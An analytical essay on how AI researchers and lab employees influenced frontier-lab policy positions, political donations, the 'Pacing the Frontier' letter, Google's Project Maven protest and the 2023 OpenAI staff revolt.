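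Newsom chose the experts who influenced these laws. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had supported SB 1047, while Li had publicly opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill and then asked Li to help lead the next attempt. When researchers disagree, a politician can usually find some who recommend what he was already willing to do. But the panel did more than give Newsom political cover, because it recommended independent assessment when no state required it.

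In Britain, researchers built a testing programme from inside government. The government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023, which became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its research director, and Jade Leung joined from OpenAI's governance team. The institute has tested leading models before release, including a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it examined with its American counterpart in 2024. But companies gave it access voluntarily, and it had no legal power to stop a launch.

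### OpenAI and the state bills

OpenAI's position on state regulation changed significantly within a year. In August 2025, it warned Newsom about a "patchwork of state rules" and asked him to align California's rules with national standards (OpenAI, 2025). In April 2026, it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. Anthropic opposed the bill (Fortune, 2026).

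Both companies then supported another Illinois bill, SB 315, which the Daily Herald describes as the first in the country to require annual third-party audits. In late August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to Fortune (2026). On 9 September it endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813.

Employees told Curi that they had helped bring about this change, but OpenAI attributes it to advances in AI. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) admits that the company had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills and says it reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

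The attack on Hugging Face probably strengthened that argument inside the company, but it can't explain the first steps. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and six days earlier *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) had already praised Illinois for advancing its safety legislation. Other developments at the labs could still explain the first steps, such as Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model could find and exploit old security flaws in widely used software.

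Staff pressure and improving models could both have mattered, but their effects are hard to separate because the employees were reacting to the same models. It would help to compare OpenAI with a lab whose models improved as fast but whose staff kept quiet, though nobody has published such a comparison.

Even if employees did change OpenAI's position, OpenAI probably did little to get these bills passed. All four California bills had cleared the legislature before it endorsed them, and Newsom signed two the same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In Illinois, SB 315 passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI's support may have reassured some legislators, and its opposition might have reduced the bill's votes, but a bill that popular would probably have passed without the company's support.

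### Brockman's donation

There is better evidence that staff influenced Greg Brockman's political spending. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future in 2025, and the group said in February 2026 that another $25 million would arrive by the end of March. The money didn't arrive in the first half of the year, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which summarises reports by the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

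On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a company blog post, according to Lovely. In the post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it and that it had never given money to a super PAC. Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future had "become so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

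Brockman's message supports the employees' account, because in it he said he regretted their unhappiness. He sent it before the Hugging Face disclosure and three months before Coxon resigned, so neither can explain it. But the payment was already more than two months late, and in May he had said he disagreed with some of the group's spending, so he may have been looking for a reason to stop. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI.

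The phrase "at this time" also left him free to change his mind. Leading the Future could manage without him, since its main super PAC had raised nearly $76 million by the end of June, according to Inc. (2026).

OpenAI employees also spent their own money. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. Inc. cites an analysis that found OpenAI staff had donated another $220,000 directly to the congressional candidates Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Pho and Waldron (2026) point out in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that this put them on the same side as their main competitor. The $25 million that Brockman didn't give was about 60 times what the employees gave, so if they did persuade him, that was worth far more than their own donations.

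The employees' victory was incomplete. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* criticizes the company's post for omitting the role of Lehane, who had advised on setting up the super PAC. Lehane still ran OpenAI's policy work in September.

### Whether researchers "neutered" OpenAI

A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that OpenAI was "no longer seen as or acting as a leader in driving policy" because its researchers had "neutered" it. The source was complaining, so had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers. But this was only one anonymous source, and a White House official told Curi that OpenAI had been an incredible partner, citing an accord it had just signed with the president.

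Curi reports that policymakers in Washington are frustrated with AI companies that oppose a proposal and later support it. If the complaint is accurate, the researchers' success could reduce their influence on government through their employer, because officials may stop consulting a company whose position they can't rely on.

The political backlash against AI also gave executives their own reason to change course. Curi reports that they had come to see some regulation as inevitable, so they were trying to shape the rules instead of blocking them. This fits with Lehane's September post, in which he asks for national rules that would apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. If executives were already moving towards regulation, employees may have had more influence on how quickly the executives moved and which bills they backed than on whether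 they accepted regulation.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of rival labs published "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter's signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier".

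They wanted the means to slow down later, but were not yet asking anyone to do so. Those means would presumably include a way for each side to check that the others had slowed.

By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026). Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google DeepMind, or 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their staff. These percentages are probably slightly too low, because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, which seems to overcount. It listed 5,567 Anthropic employees in July, while the company's own figure two months later was 5,300.

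The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own company. Mowshowitz found that xAI was the only major lab missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore mostly an appeal by staff and their employers to the government, and it is weak evidence that researchers can make a lab do something its leaders oppose.

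Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the letter "softpedaling". He said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, the authorities would close it at once. He also complained that "address emerging risks" could refer to models that hack companies today or to machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the organisers were right to choose it, because it let people with very different fears sign. He has a point, but the vagueness would also let the government claim it had met the request by funding a little research.

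State lawmakers also took up the idea. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the legislators who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They used the letter's phrase "pace the frontier" and went further than its signatories had. The statement came four days before Coxon resigned, so the letter had reached some elected officials without his help.

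Employees had asked the federal government to make a slowdown possible because companies couldn't manage it alone, but these state lawmakers gave the job back to the companies. They have little choice, since states can't negotiate with China. On 9 September OpenAI promised to push for international agreement on when AI development should slow or stop. Neither response came from the federal government.

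### Google and Project Maven

Some Google employees had tried a more confrontational approach in 2018. Under Project Maven, the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that said Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen people resigned.

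In June 2018 Google told staff that it would let the contract lapse in 2019. It then published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons. The employees had won most of what they asked for within a few months.

The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and by 2025 its Maven contract was worth up to about $1.3 billion, compared with a reported $9 million or more for Google's original contract. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise on weapons, and two of its executives cited global competition over AI. The protest changed Google's behaviour for about seven years, but it is hard to see any lasting effect on how the American military uses AI.

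Employees at Google and OpenAI seem to have learned that a protest at one company can't stop another from taking a contract, though a protest at all of them might. In early 2026, when Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its models, hundreds of them signed a joint letter. They accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI still reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days, although it said the terms kept limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

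### The threat to leave OpenAI

The most successful staff revolt at a frontier lab was over who led the company, not regulation. On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Abrams and Williams (2023) reported in *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* that hundreds of employees sided with him over the weekend. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to remove him. Altman was chief executive again within five days, with a mostly new board.

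OpenAI could not have carried on without nine-tenths of its staff, many of whom were very hard to replace. The board could also meet their main demand with a single decision. Microsoft had publicly offered to hire all of them, so they could act on principle without giving up a salary. *Business Insider* later reported that few employees wanted to work at Microsoft, but the board could not safely assume that they were bluffing.

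The threat to quit also became less risky as more people joined it, so each new signature gave the remaining employees another reason to sign. A researcher who quits alone gives up valuable shares and barely changes the company. If nearly everyone else is leaving, the shares may soon be worth very little, so staying is also risky.

The table compares the revolt with the other campaigns.

| Campaign | People who took part | What they wanted | Alternative employer | Result |
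|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | About 5% of staff | An end to Maven and to work on warfare | Other technology companies, but few threatened to go | Google let the contract lapse and kept its weapons pledge until 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 90% of staff | Altman's return and a new board | Microsoft, for everyone | Altman returned within five days |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Number unknown | Distance from Leading the Future | Anthropic and other labs | Brockman did not pay the second $25 million |
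| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1,324 people at several labs | Government tools for slowing AI | None, as nobody threatened to leave | Two labs and some state lawmakers supported the idea |

The Google protest shows that a campaign can succeed without a majority or a mass threat to quit. Maven brought in very little of Google's revenue, so Pichai could drop it at little cost, and he knew exactly what would satisfy most of the protesters. Brockman's donation was a similar case, since OpenAI lost nothing when he kept his money. Slowing the development of a new model would cost a lab far more, and employees who wanted that would probably need numbers closer to those of 2023.

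They would also lack some of the help that OpenAI's staff had in 2023. Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back then, and employees were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. In a dispute over whether to delay a profitable model, investors would probably oppose the delay, and so might many employees with shares.

The staff revolt at OpenAI gives people who want safer AI little reason for comfort. OpenAI had given its board the power to dismiss the chief executive so that the company would put its mission before profit. When the board used that power, the staff forced it to reverse the decision, and two of the directors who had worried most about safety, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. The revolt shows that employees can overrule the people in charge of a lab, but they may do so to make the lab less cautious.

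An OpenAI researcher who threatens to join Anthropic gives OpenAI a good reason to listen, but if the threat fails and the researcher leaves, they will speed up a rival lab. A researcher at Anthropic who thinks every frontier lab is reckless can only threaten to leave for a non-profit or a government institute, which probably pays much less.

### Whether researchers need the public

Public attention and researchers' influence often reinforce each other. Researchers supplied the warning that spread in September 2026, and public concern can help them at work. For example, Brockman said in his Slack message that he was sorry Leading the Future kept "reflecting on the company". Employees could use the company's reputation against him only because people outside OpenAI cared about the connection.

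British ministers announced their AI taskforce a week before Hinton left Google, and at first they talked as much about building up British AI as about making it safe. After that spring's public warnings they emphasised safety far more, and the researchers they hired could build a programme to test for it.

Most of the achievements researchers can point to in 2026 came before Coxon's post. Brockman sent his message in June, the pacing letter appeared in July, and the California bills cleared the legislature before Coxon resigned. OpenAI endorsed those bills a day after his post, but it was probably already preparing its detailed statement on four bills, and Lehane cites an essay by the company's chief scientist, not Coxon. Researchers didn't need a viral resignation in these cases, though general unease about AI may have helped in all of them.

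Public attention can also work against researchers. Executives who fear bad publicity may share less with their own staff, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has already made others wonder what they are allowed to say. Politicians under pressure to act quickly may choose a simple measure over one that experts have spent a year designing. There is little evidence of the second problem so far, since Congress has passed nothing and California's laws followed its experts' advice fairly closely.

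How much researchers need the public probably depends on what they are trying to change. A company may give way over a political donation, a military contract or a lobbying position to avoid embarrassment, because outsiders can see these. But outsiders usually can't see how a lab tests a model that only its own staff use, or what result would make the lab stop. Researchers can't count on public pressure over these practices unless someone tells the public about them, so their influence depends mainly on how much the lab needs them.
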